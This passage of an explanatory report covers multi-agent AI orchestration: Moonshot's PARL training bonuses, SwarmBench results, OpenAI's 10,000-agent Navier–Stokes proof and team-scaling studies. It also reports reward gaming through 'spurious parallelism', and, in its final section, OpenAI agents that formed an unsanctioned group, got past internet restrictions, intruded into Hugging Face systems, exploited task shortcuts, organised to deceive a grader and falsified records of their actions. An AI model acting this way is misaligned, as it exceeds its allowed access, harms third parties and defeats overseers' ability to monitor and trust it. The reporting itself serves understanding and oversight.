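The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the bonuses count. Moonshot gradually reduced both to zero during training.

The bonus for parallel work is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An inexperienced orchestrator gives vague instructions and combines the answers badly, so its first attempts at teamwork may score worse than working alone. Training then makes teamwork rarer before the orchestrator gets better at it. Once every attempt in a group is solo, the group contains no evidence that splitting the work could help. Rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents keeps some team attempts in the group.

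But an orchestrator can collect this bonus by creating subagents that do nothing useful, which the Kimi Team call "spurious parallelism". The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent that. The team don't publish the weights or exact formulas for the two bonuses, but an invented example shows how the bonuses interact. Suppose the parallel term is 1 whenever the orchestrator creates subagents, the finish term is the share of subtasks completed, and each weight starts at 0.2.

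| What the orchestrator does | Task performance | With the parallel bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Works alone, but creates subagents that finish nothing | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Splits the real work clumsily, with 90% of subtasks finished | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Works alone, but gives subagents trivial errands | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With only the parallel bonus, creating useless subagents scores higher than splitting the real work. Adding the finish bonus makes splitting the real work score higher than creating useless subagents, but assigning trivial tasks scores highest because subagents can always finish them. A finish bonus of this kind therefore can't prevent spurious parallelism by itself. Once the bonus weights reach zero, trivial tasks earn nothing extra.

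The bonuses must also fade because some tasks are better done alone. If a single agent would score 0.70 on a task and a team 0.60, full bonuses could raise the team's reward to 0.98 and teach the orchestrator to use the team even though it does worse. The orchestrator will go back to working alone if the bonus weights fall while real teamwork still scores only 0.35, but if they fall too late, it may have spent most of its training on trivial subtasks.

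During K2.5's training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. This is consistent with the orchestrator learning to split tasks usefully, but the bonuses also rewarded parallel work directly. Without knowing the schedule for reducing the bonus weights, it is hard to tell how much of the rise would have happened without the bonuses.

### Counting only the slowest path

Moonshot also limited the length of an episode by counting its critical steps. When several subagents work at the same time, only the slowest one delays the result:

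critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent in that stage)

For the team with subagents that take 10, 14 and 30 steps, the orchestrator's choices affect the two counts differently:

| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| All three subagents work at once | 58 | 4 + 30 = 34 |
| The 30-step job becomes two jobs of 15 | 58 | 4 + 15 = 19 |
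| The same, plus five idle subagents | 58 | 19 |
| The same, plus ten subagents that repeat a 15-step job | 208 | 19 |
| The original 30-step job starts only after the other two end | 58 | 4 + 14 + 30 = 48 |

With a limit of 25 critical steps, the original team would run out of steps before finishing, but it would finish if the orchestrator divided the longest job. The limit rewards balancing assignments and starting independent jobs at the same time. Idle subagents don't help because they don't shorten the slowest path.

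They don't lose anything either, nor do the ten that duplicate work, even though they more than triple the total number of steps. Critical steps measure delay, so they give the orchestrator no reason to save computing power. They are also only a rough measure of time, because a web search and a six-hour experiment can each count as one step. A research team trained this way could therefore look fast even if it spent all day waiting for one result.

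### What the swarm added

The Kimi Team used three benchmarks to compare the swarm with K2.5 working alone. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. WideSearch requires the agent to compile tables of facts from many pages, and its score reflects both the share of entries that are correct and the share of required entries the agent found.

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 swarm | Gain |
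|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

The swarm's gain on BrowseComp looks large mainly because the single agent ran out of context. K2.5's context holds 256,000 tokens, and Moonshot counted any question that needed more as a failure. Each subagent in the swarm had its own context. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history and continue, its score rose 14.3 points to 74.9. That cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5, and Moonshot ran the benchmark only once per condition.

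The Kimi Team argue that a swarm manages context better than an agent that discards its history, because that agent also loses what it had learned, while subagents send back the useful results and leave out the rest. The swarm scored higher with fewer critical steps, but that count excludes most of its subagents' work.

The gain on Moonshot's own benchmark may partly reflect training on similar tasks. The benchmark covers open web search, downloading files, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words, and the first three closely resemble the training tasks. A separate score for long-form writing would have tested transfer better, but the published result combines all four into one number.

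The swarm was also faster on WideSearch. The single agent took about 1.8 units of time to reach a score of 30%, while the swarm took about 0.6. To reach 70%, the single agent took about 7 units and the swarm about 1.6. The swarm was thus 3 times as fast at the lower target and about 4.5 times as fast at the higher one. Moonshot AI describes the same range as a reduction in critical steps, which it says translates into a time saving of up to 4.5 times, so it isn't clear how directly the company measured time. In the announcement, it also reports an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would make the swarm five times as fast.

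Speed alone is a poor measure of efficiency. If ten subagents worked throughout and finished 4.5 times sooner than one agent, they would use about 2.2 times as much agent time. Some of the extra could be a parallelisation penalty, meaning computing power the team wastes on duplicated work, messages and split context, and some could be useful extra searching. The total number of tokens would help to separate the two, but the comparison doesn't include it.

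Three other experiments are missing. Moonshot didn't test the same model with the same subagent tools before PARL, so the gains could come from having subagents at all rather than from learning to manage them. It didn't give a single agent the swarm's total budget. It also didn't train versions with each bonus removed, so the explanation of what the bonuses prevent is plausible but untested.

A demonstration in the paper suggests why the first of these matters. K2.5 received 32 recordings of a video game, 24 hours in all, and had to build a web page about them. It created 32 subagents to study one recording each, and later nine more to cut short clips. But its notes mention an instruction file with directions to use parallel subagents for large videos, so the split was at least partly somebody else's idea. For one clip, the orchestrator also wrote out the complete editing command, leaving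 the subagent only to run it. The orchestrator could have done that itself, which makes this task close to the trivial errands in the invented example.

### Larger swarms and stronger single agents

In April 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. A run that reached both limits would average about 13 steps per subagent, slightly fewer than under the previous limits. The company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* attributes the newer swarm to PARL as well, but the K2.6 announcement contains no new training result. The larger limits describe what customers can run and don't measure how well an orchestrator learns to manage 300 subagents.

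K2.6 also offers Claw Groups, which let people and agents running on other companies' models join a team. K2.6 assigns the work and reassigns it if an agent stalls. Claw Groups could be a good test of whether the orchestrator can manage unfamiliar partners, but Moonshot gives no scores for them. The longest runs in Moonshot's announcement didn't rely on large teams. One agent worked on a coding problem for 13 hours, and another looked after the company's training systems for five days.

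The swarm's advantage on BrowseComp has not grown, and single agents have caught up quickly. Moonshot AI's July 2026 announcement, *Kimi K3*, introduces a model with a one-million-token context and gives only single-agent scores for this test.

| Model | Alone, no context management | Alone, with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| K2.6 | not given | 83.2 | 86.3 |
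| K3 | 90.4 | 91.2 | not given |

Each new model working alone beat the previous model's swarm. On WideSearch, K2.6 alone also scored slightly higher than the K2.5 swarm, at 80.8 against 79.0. K3's result without context management is especially informative, because a larger context removed the problem that had made K2.5 look so much worse alone. Teams can still save time, and some research projects won't fit into a million tokens, but a team's advantage on a fixed benchmark may disappear when the next model comes out.

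Moonshot AI still sells the swarm, and its help page, *Agent Swarm*, lists a K3 version with the same limits as K2.6. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the newest model, K3.1 Pro, as a further trained version of K3. Moonshot has since published K3.1 Pro's weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so outside researchers can test the model's orchestration against a single agent with the same budget.

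### SwarmBench: the same job with unfamiliar workers

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. An orchestrator saw only part of the material and could not use the task's tools or answer by itself. It had to create subagents and choose a model for each from six options, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These were all run-time teams. For K2.5, which Zhang calls the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator, the benchmark is also a rough test of whether its training carries over to new subagent models and tools.

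| Task | What the team has to do | Best score | K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 83.0 | 57.1 |
| Batch Download | Find the right files among near-copies | 87.8 | 36.5 |
| Multi-Text Understanding | Answer questions about more than 24 documents | 48.8 | 22.5 |
| Multi-Perspective Analysis | Review a scientific paper from several angles | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| Root Cause Analysis | Explain a software failure from logs and other records | 10.0 | 8.8 |
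| Treasure Hunt | Explore a hidden map and bring back chests | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Long-Text Generation | Write a survey article from several papers | 58.7 | 40.7 |
| Wide Search | Fill a table with facts from the web | 38.7 | 12.1 |

GPT-5.4 had the best score on six of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the other two. K2.5 came second on Root Cause Analysis and Treasure Hunt, where every model did badly, but only ninth overall:

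| Orchestrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 35.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 |

General ability doesn't explain K2.5's low rank. In Moonshot's own single-agent tests on WideSearch, K2.5 scored 72.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 32.5. When the two models worked as orchestrators on SwarmBench's version of WideSearch, K2.5 scored 12.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 30.4. K2.5 also did poorly on Batch Download, although its PARL training had included large downloading tasks. GPT-5-mini scored 45.7 on Batch Download without a team.

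These results don't show that PARL failed, because Gao and colleagues didn't test K2.5 without it. SwarmBench also removed parts of K2.5's usual setup, including its own search tools and subagents from its own model family. Training only with those subagents would do little to teach an orchestrator how to choose between models. Still, whatever K2.5 learned gave it no general advantage when the workers and tools changed.

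K2.5's training to run subagents in parallel does seem to have carried over, since it had more running at once, on average, than any other orchestrator. The link with PARL is uncertain, though, because Qwen3.5-397B ran almost as many. Gao and colleagues also measured the time saved by dividing the combined running time of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. K2.5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this measure, and Gemini 3 Flash did best with only a moderate number of subagents. The measure also overstates the time saved by teams that duplicate work, because the duplicated work adds to the combined running time.

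Combining results was the most consistent weakness across the ten models. A language model graded how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the answers, and combining scored lowest. Its grades for that skill correlated at 0.73 with a human annotator's, so this is reasonable but imperfect evidence. The weakness matters for PARL because its two bonuses reward creating subagents and getting subtasks finished, so the orchestrator learns to combine answers only from the final score.

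Treasure Hunt shows a different problem, because the orchestrator must change its plan as its scouts discover more of the map. The orchestrator stays at a base and sends out scouts to find keys and open chests, and carriers to bring the chests back. The map has nine by nine squares, most of them hidden at first. The three chests are worth 100, 200 and 300 points. GPT-5.4 had the best score, 10.3%, or about 62 points per game, which is less than the 100-point copper chest. The weak subagents may partly explain the low score, but the result is discouraging for research, where plans also have to change with each finding.

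SwarmBench includes one of the controls missing from Moonshot's tests. Gao and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone, a budget equal to the average cost of a swarm it led. On Long-Text Generation, the larger budget raised its score from 26.2 to 31.3, while the swarm scored 40.5. The extra budget explains only about a third of the swarm's lead over the single agent on its original budget. Some of the remaining lead may come from models that write better rather than from better organisation, because the swarm could use six different models and the single agent only one. The swarm also won on Multi-Text Understanding and Wide Search, but not on Root Cause Analysis.

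Another comparison separates the effect of having subagents from the effect of running them in parallel. AOrchestra, which also creates subagents but runs them one after another, scored 38.6 on Wide Search with GPT-5.4 in charge, compared with 38.7 for the parallel swarm. On Multi-Text Understanding, the parallel swarm scored 48.8 and AOrchestra 36.0. Depending on the task, running subagents in parallel may save time without improving the answer.

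Gao and colleagues also improved orchestration without changing any model's weights. Their method, SwarmExp, turns records of earlier runs into three kinds of notes: general workflows, practical tips and descriptions of what each subagent model does well. The orchestrator reads the notes before it starts. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on Root Cause Analysis and from 48.2 to 54.7 on Long-Text Generation. The notes came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so they may contain hints about its examples. Removing the descriptions of the subagent models lowered scores most, which fits the idea that an orchestrator needs information about its subagents' strengths.

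Notes from GPT-5.4's runs helped four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 comparisons, but they didn't always help on a different kind of task. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the orchestrator, notes from any of the other three tasks improved Long-Text Generation. On Wide Search, notes from earlier Wide Search runs raised the score from 19.1 to 23.6, while notes from Multi-Text Understanding lowered it to 11.4.

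## OpenAI's 10,000-agent proof and the value of extra agents

Moonshot's largest swarm has 300 subagents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in less than four days. OpenAI has never given the same problem to one agent, so the result doesn't show that a team of this size can do what one agent can't. The evidence on what the extra agents added comes mainly from OpenAI's later results with single agents and from tests of much smaller teams.

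### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where speeds grow without limit in a finite time, despite the smoothing effect of viscosity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up while its energy stays finite, and the huge terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. A computer has checked every step of the proof using the programming language Lean, and Quanta Magazine reports that this has given mathematicians confidence in it.

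The effort began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute drew up in 2000. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and it was already much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The company set it to work on every Millennium problem still open, along with a few others. The work then went through six stages:

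1. Separate groups of agents received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They proved that a flow can break down there even with no outside force.
3. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. It moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof.
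4. When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.
5. After the groups had explored different approaches, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts.
6. A group guided in this way, with about 10,000 agents running at once, reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

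The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents had done all of this over the full 88 hours, each would have written 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, about three an hour. These averages are rough, because other groups also worked on the problem and the winning group may have been smaller at first, but the agents clearly spent most of their effort on their own work.

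Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, though OpenAI's actual cost to run the internal model may be higher or lower.

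### How the agents were organised

Moonshot's subagents can report only to their orchestrator. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, sees this as a weakness of most designs. In an interview published in Chinese translation as InfoQ's *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (2026), he says that a subagent that doesn't understand its assignment has to either guess or stop and send back a question. OpenAI's agents can message one another at any time, and each message goes straight into the recipient's context. They have a few similar tools and otherwise work out their own arrangements. Hierarchies emerged, including something like middle managers. The agents could draw on some guidance from OpenAI about sensible communication and on the large amount of human writing about organisations in their training data.

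The 10,000 agents worked as a team at run time. They may well have practised teamwork in training, because Brown says that OpenAI trains its models to cooperate in environments with several agents. The company hasn't disclosed how large those training teams were, how it rewarded them or how much of this training the new model received. OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained 10,000 agents on their joint results at this scale, because detecting one agent's contribution to the shared score would take about 40,000 episodes, by the earlier calculation. At $6.5 million each, those episodes would cost $260 billion.

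OpenAI's announcement also doesn't say how many groups there were, what share of the agents worked on each approach, or how many tokens the successful approach used. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much work was duplicated, or whether the successful idea came from thousands of agents or a handful.

### What the team did not do alone

People made several of the decisions that shaped the run. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes more promising, moved the agents, and had Codex spread ideas between groups. These decisions require a view of the whole project, and SwarmBench's orchestrators handled decisions of this kind worst. The run is therefore much better evidence that agents can carry out a long search than that they can direct one.

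The agents may also have benefited from earlier work. Scientific American reports that on 15 August, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved that the Euler equations can break down. They used an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa that relies on the outside force. The magazine also reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up the proof after learning that he and Alpöge had been using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

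OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof uses an outside force and OpenAI's doesn't, which suggests that the agents reached at least that result independently. The rumour did help OpenAI choose where to look, because it suggested that such problems might be within reach, but the groups still had to find out which answer was right. The agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, so published mathematics was probably available to them, as it would be to any researcher.

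### Less than 10% of the credit

In InfoQ's translation, Brown gives the multi-agent system less than 10% of the credit for the success. He argues that most of it belongs to a very strong general model that can work for a long time and think in parallel. Brown builds multi-agent systems for a living and has no obvious reason to play down their importance, which makes his remark more credible. But OpenAI hadn't tried the problem with a single agent, so the 10% figure isn't a measurement. Brown also told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that "we don't have very good science on multi-agent scaling" at this size.

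It is also unclear what the 10% refers to. Much of what a team of agents does is think in parallel, so Brown may be discounting only the coordination between agents, not their number. And if both the model and the team were necessary, the credit can't be divided between them into percentages. Difference rewards have the same problem.

The best support for Brown's view came a month later. On 6 October, OpenAI published a collection of new mathematical results from its internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In* (2026) puts the number at 372, all of which solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. They include a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company says that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*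 reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

These results show that the model can do original mathematics without a team, but one agent might still have been unable to solve Navier–Stokes. The collection contains the problems the model solved, and those may have been easier. The average of three hours is also weak evidence about the hardest cases. The Euler proof, which OpenAI expected to be easier than Navier–Stokes, took up to 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes.

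The timing of the proof also doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed. 许 reports in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己* that Brown had expected a Millennium problem to fall in about 2028. He had noticed that the math problems AI could solve were ones that would take a person about ten times longer each year, going from about ten minutes for an AIME problem to 100 minutes for an International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The proof came roughly two years ahead of that trend. The new model may have been better than the trend predicted, or the enormous amount of computing power may have let it do what a single agent would manage only in a later generation. The October results make it likely that the model itself was a large part of the explanation.

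### Paying twice as much to finish in half the time

A language model writes one token after another, so an agent that thinks for longer takes longer to answer. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) describe how OpenAI's models went from thinking for seconds to thinking for hours. At some point, people no longer want to wait. Having several agents think at once saves time but usually costs more, because no single agent's context contains everything the team has learned.

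OpenAI has published measurements of this trade-off for small teams. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced Ultra, a setting in which four agents work in parallel by default:

| Test | One agent | Four agents | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, hard web searches | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| SEC-Bench Pro, demonstrating software flaws | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

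The gains are two or three points on each test. The four agents also used more tokens in total, and the table doesn't show how one agent would score with that many tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra thinking rather than from working together. The evidence for speed is stronger. In OpenAI's charts, which also show 16 agents on BrowseComp and SEC-Bench Pro, adding agents produced better scores in less time on all three tests. The times and costs are estimates from a simulation based on how the models behave in normal use.

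Brown describes the pattern in simple terms. On some tests, four agents finish in half the time, so the user pays for twice as much work. Sixteen agents follow a similar pattern but are slightly less efficient. Suppose one agent needs eight hours for a job and an hour of its work costs $10. If the pattern held exactly, each fourfold increase in the team would halve the time:

| Agents | Hours until finished | Agent-hours used | Cost | Speed-up | Speed-up per agent |
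|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | $80 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | $160 | 2 | 50% |
| 16 | 2 | 32 | $320 | 4 | 25% |

With no parallelisation penalty, the four agents would finish in two hours and the job would still cost $80. The penalty is the extra eight agent-hours. Brown calls the speed-up a little less than linear, but his example is well below linear, since four agents finish the job only twice as fast as one.

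In this pattern, the speed-up is the square root of the number of agents. For 10,000 agents it would be 100-fold, so a single agent would have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year, to solve Navier–Stokes. It would have written 1.3 billion tokens, costing about $65,000 instead of the team's $6.5 million, so 99% of the team's spending would have gone toward finishing sooner. If the speed-up had been perfectly linear, a single agent would have needed 100 years and the same $6.5 million.

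Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because 10,000 agents is 625 times the largest team in OpenAI's published tests. Brown suggests measuring teams of 64, 128 and 256 to find the trend. He thinks a thorough comparison at 10,000 would cost too much, though OpenAI has already paid for one run of that size.

### Which tasks divide well

The size of the penalty depends on the task. Brown considers web research the easiest to divide, because agents can read different sources without waiting for one another. He thinks mathematics is less suitable but still good, because agents can try different approaches at once and warn each other about dead ends. He doubts that 10,000 agents would write a better novel than one, since each chapter depends on what happened in the others.

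A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much such dependence matters. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and n agents can share the rest perfectly, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If a third of the work is sequential, four agents finish twice as fast as one, the same speedup as in Brown's example. Sixteen agents are only 2.7 times as fast, and even 10,000 are just under three times as fast. Agents write no tokens while they wait for a sequential step, so waiting barely changes the total cost. In Brown's example the cost doubled, which suggests duplicated or less efficient work rather than waiting.

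Mathematics suits large teams unusually well in this respect. 许 reports that Brown believes progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, while machine-learning researchers have to train models and wait for the results. Five 48-hour experiments, each based on the one before, take at least ten days however many agents are available. The four agents improving an image classifier could run different experiments at once if they had enough processors, but they had to wait for a result before they could build on it.

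### Small teams on equal budgets

One of the best-known early successes was also in web research. In 2025, Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent gave separate searches to subagents. On the company's own test, it scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. It also used far more tokens, about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better organisation rather than the extra tokens.

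Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate them. Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave single agents and run-time teams the same tools, prompts and limit on the total number of steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The teams took four forms:

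- **Independent** agents worked separately, and software joined their answers together without checking them.
- **Centralised** agents reported to an orchestrator, which assigned and checked the work.
- **Decentralised** agents discussed the task with one another.
- **Hybrid** teams had an orchestrator and also let members talk to each other.

Changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +81%.

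| Benchmark | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, company analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

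The average over all the benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but results varied by task. In Finance Agent, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings and a third could study the effects on its operations, while an orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralised team used one agent for the crafting and two unnecessary ones to research the recipe and check the inventory.

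The study is often cited for the rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Its own results don't support such a sharp cutoff. On WorkBench, single agents scored well above 45%, and the best team still did better. On Finance Agent, OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone and 79% in centralised teams. Kim and colleagues calculated the threshold from a statistical model in which the general effect of adding agents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the threshold is very uncertain too. The model also explains only 37% of the variation in scores on data that wasn't used to fit it. It is more useful for choosing between forms of organisation, since it predicted the best one in 87% of new cases.

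The budgets, though nominally equal, also seem to have differed. Compared with a single agent, Kim and colleagues report overheads of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised, 285% for centralised and 515% for hybrid ones, which they say means using 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. If the teams did use that much more, some of the gain on Finance Agent could come from extra reading, and the losses on PlanCraft look even worse. None of the teams had more than four agents, and the models date from 2025. GPT-5.6 Ultra later improved on single-agent scores of between 71% and 90%, although it wasn't limited to the single agent's budget.

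*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a later study, looked at slightly larger teams that built web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book, which argues that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

Eight may not be the best team size, though. Suppose one agent uses 8 million tokens, eight agents use 16 million and 16 agents use 40 million. Use per agent is then 8 million, 2 million and 2.5 million. It is lowest with eight agents, but together they still use twice as many tokens as one. Tokens per agent also don't measure how good the application is or how soon it is ready. The result is more useful as a warning that beyond a certain size, each additional agent makes all the others use more tokens.

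### What one successful run can show

The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a very large team can function. Ten thousand agents wrote to one another for days and, however much work they duplicated, produced a correct proof. This wasn't obvious beforehand, given how badly some teams of four did on PlanCraft. The run also sets an upper limit on the price, since this model solved the problem in 88 hours for some millions of dollars, but it doesn't show how much less would have been enough.

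It also can't separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of making more attempts. Suppose each agent, working alone for the same time, had one chance in 3,000 of finding the proof. By the best-of-N formula, the chance that at least one of 10,000 would succeed is about 96%. Copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Mathematics suits making many separate attempts because a proof can be checked, although at 17 hours of formalisation per candidate, OpenAI couldn't have easily checked thousands of them.

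Sharing ideas seems to have helped. The Navier–Stokes agents started from the Euler proof, and the winning group received ideas from the other groups. But OpenAI's staff and Codex arranged both, so these exchanges are weaker evidence that the messages agents sent each other helped. Ten thousand agents working separately with the same two sets of ideas might also have found the proof.

The most informative control would therefore be another 10,000 agents with the same prompts and token budget but no way to message each other. A run with 1,000 agents for 880 hours, or about 37 days, would show how much of the benefit came from speed. Both runs would need the original versions of the model and a copy of the internet from before 8 September, because agents that could look up the published proof wouldn't have to discover it.

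Such comparisons would cost much less on smaller problems. At the same cost per agent-hour as the Navier–Stokes estimate, the Euler run would have cost about $37,000. For less than $1 million, OpenAI could run ten problems of that size twice each, once with 100 agents that can exchange messages and once with 100 that can't.

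## OpenAI agents that cooperated when nobody had asked them to

OpenAI gave the agents that solved Navier–Stokes a shared problem and a way to send messages. Between May and July 2026, other OpenAI agents were working on separate tasks and had not been given a way to write to one another, but they found one. About 1,200 of them formed a group with goals that nobody had given them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

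Nobody trained this group as a team or assembled it at run time. But its members had practised cooperation in much smaller teams, so the incidents are evidence about whether teamwork transfers to new settings. If that practice explains what happened, the habit of teamwork carried over to new tasks, unfamiliar agents and a far larger group.

### From one note to 1,200 agents

OpenAI's technical report on the incidents dates the first message to 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on an internal service that many agents used: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began to add their own.

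Staff saw parts of this several times without realizing how extensive it was. A team noticed an agent using the improvised message board around 26 May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

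By the next evening the agents had a new board. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files as a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports these figures. The three researchers, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

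The agents also got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face later counted 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, including about two and a half days inside its systems, according to the summary of its timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion, and it said so publicly the next day.

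Early accounts were less clear about how the group began. Fortune (2026) described a model that created several copies of itself, which then worked together. That would have been ordinary delegation. OpenAI's later report describes agents from separate runs that came across each other's notes. This is much stranger, because nothing in their assigned tasks gave them a reason to help each other.

### How the group organised itself

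The agent that started the July board was running out of budget when another agent arrived with the same task and far more budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second became a coordinator. While active, the coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and recipients often delegated parts of their work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

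The agents also developed rules for shared resources. One agent could own a piece of work, and others could call for a hold or a veto. When the owner of one component stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate. Other attempts went badly. For example, one agent gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead.

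Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. This is a judgement, since nobody gave a single agent the same budget. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and some of the agents they were investigating ran on the same model.

Within hours, the agents had found an unintended way to work out the answers to their tasks. They wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained this way, so they organised an effort to deceive it, which became the group's largest project. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, mostly as small tests. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the answer it already had. But submitting ended an agent's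 run, so none could try it and tell the others what happened.

### Brown's explanation

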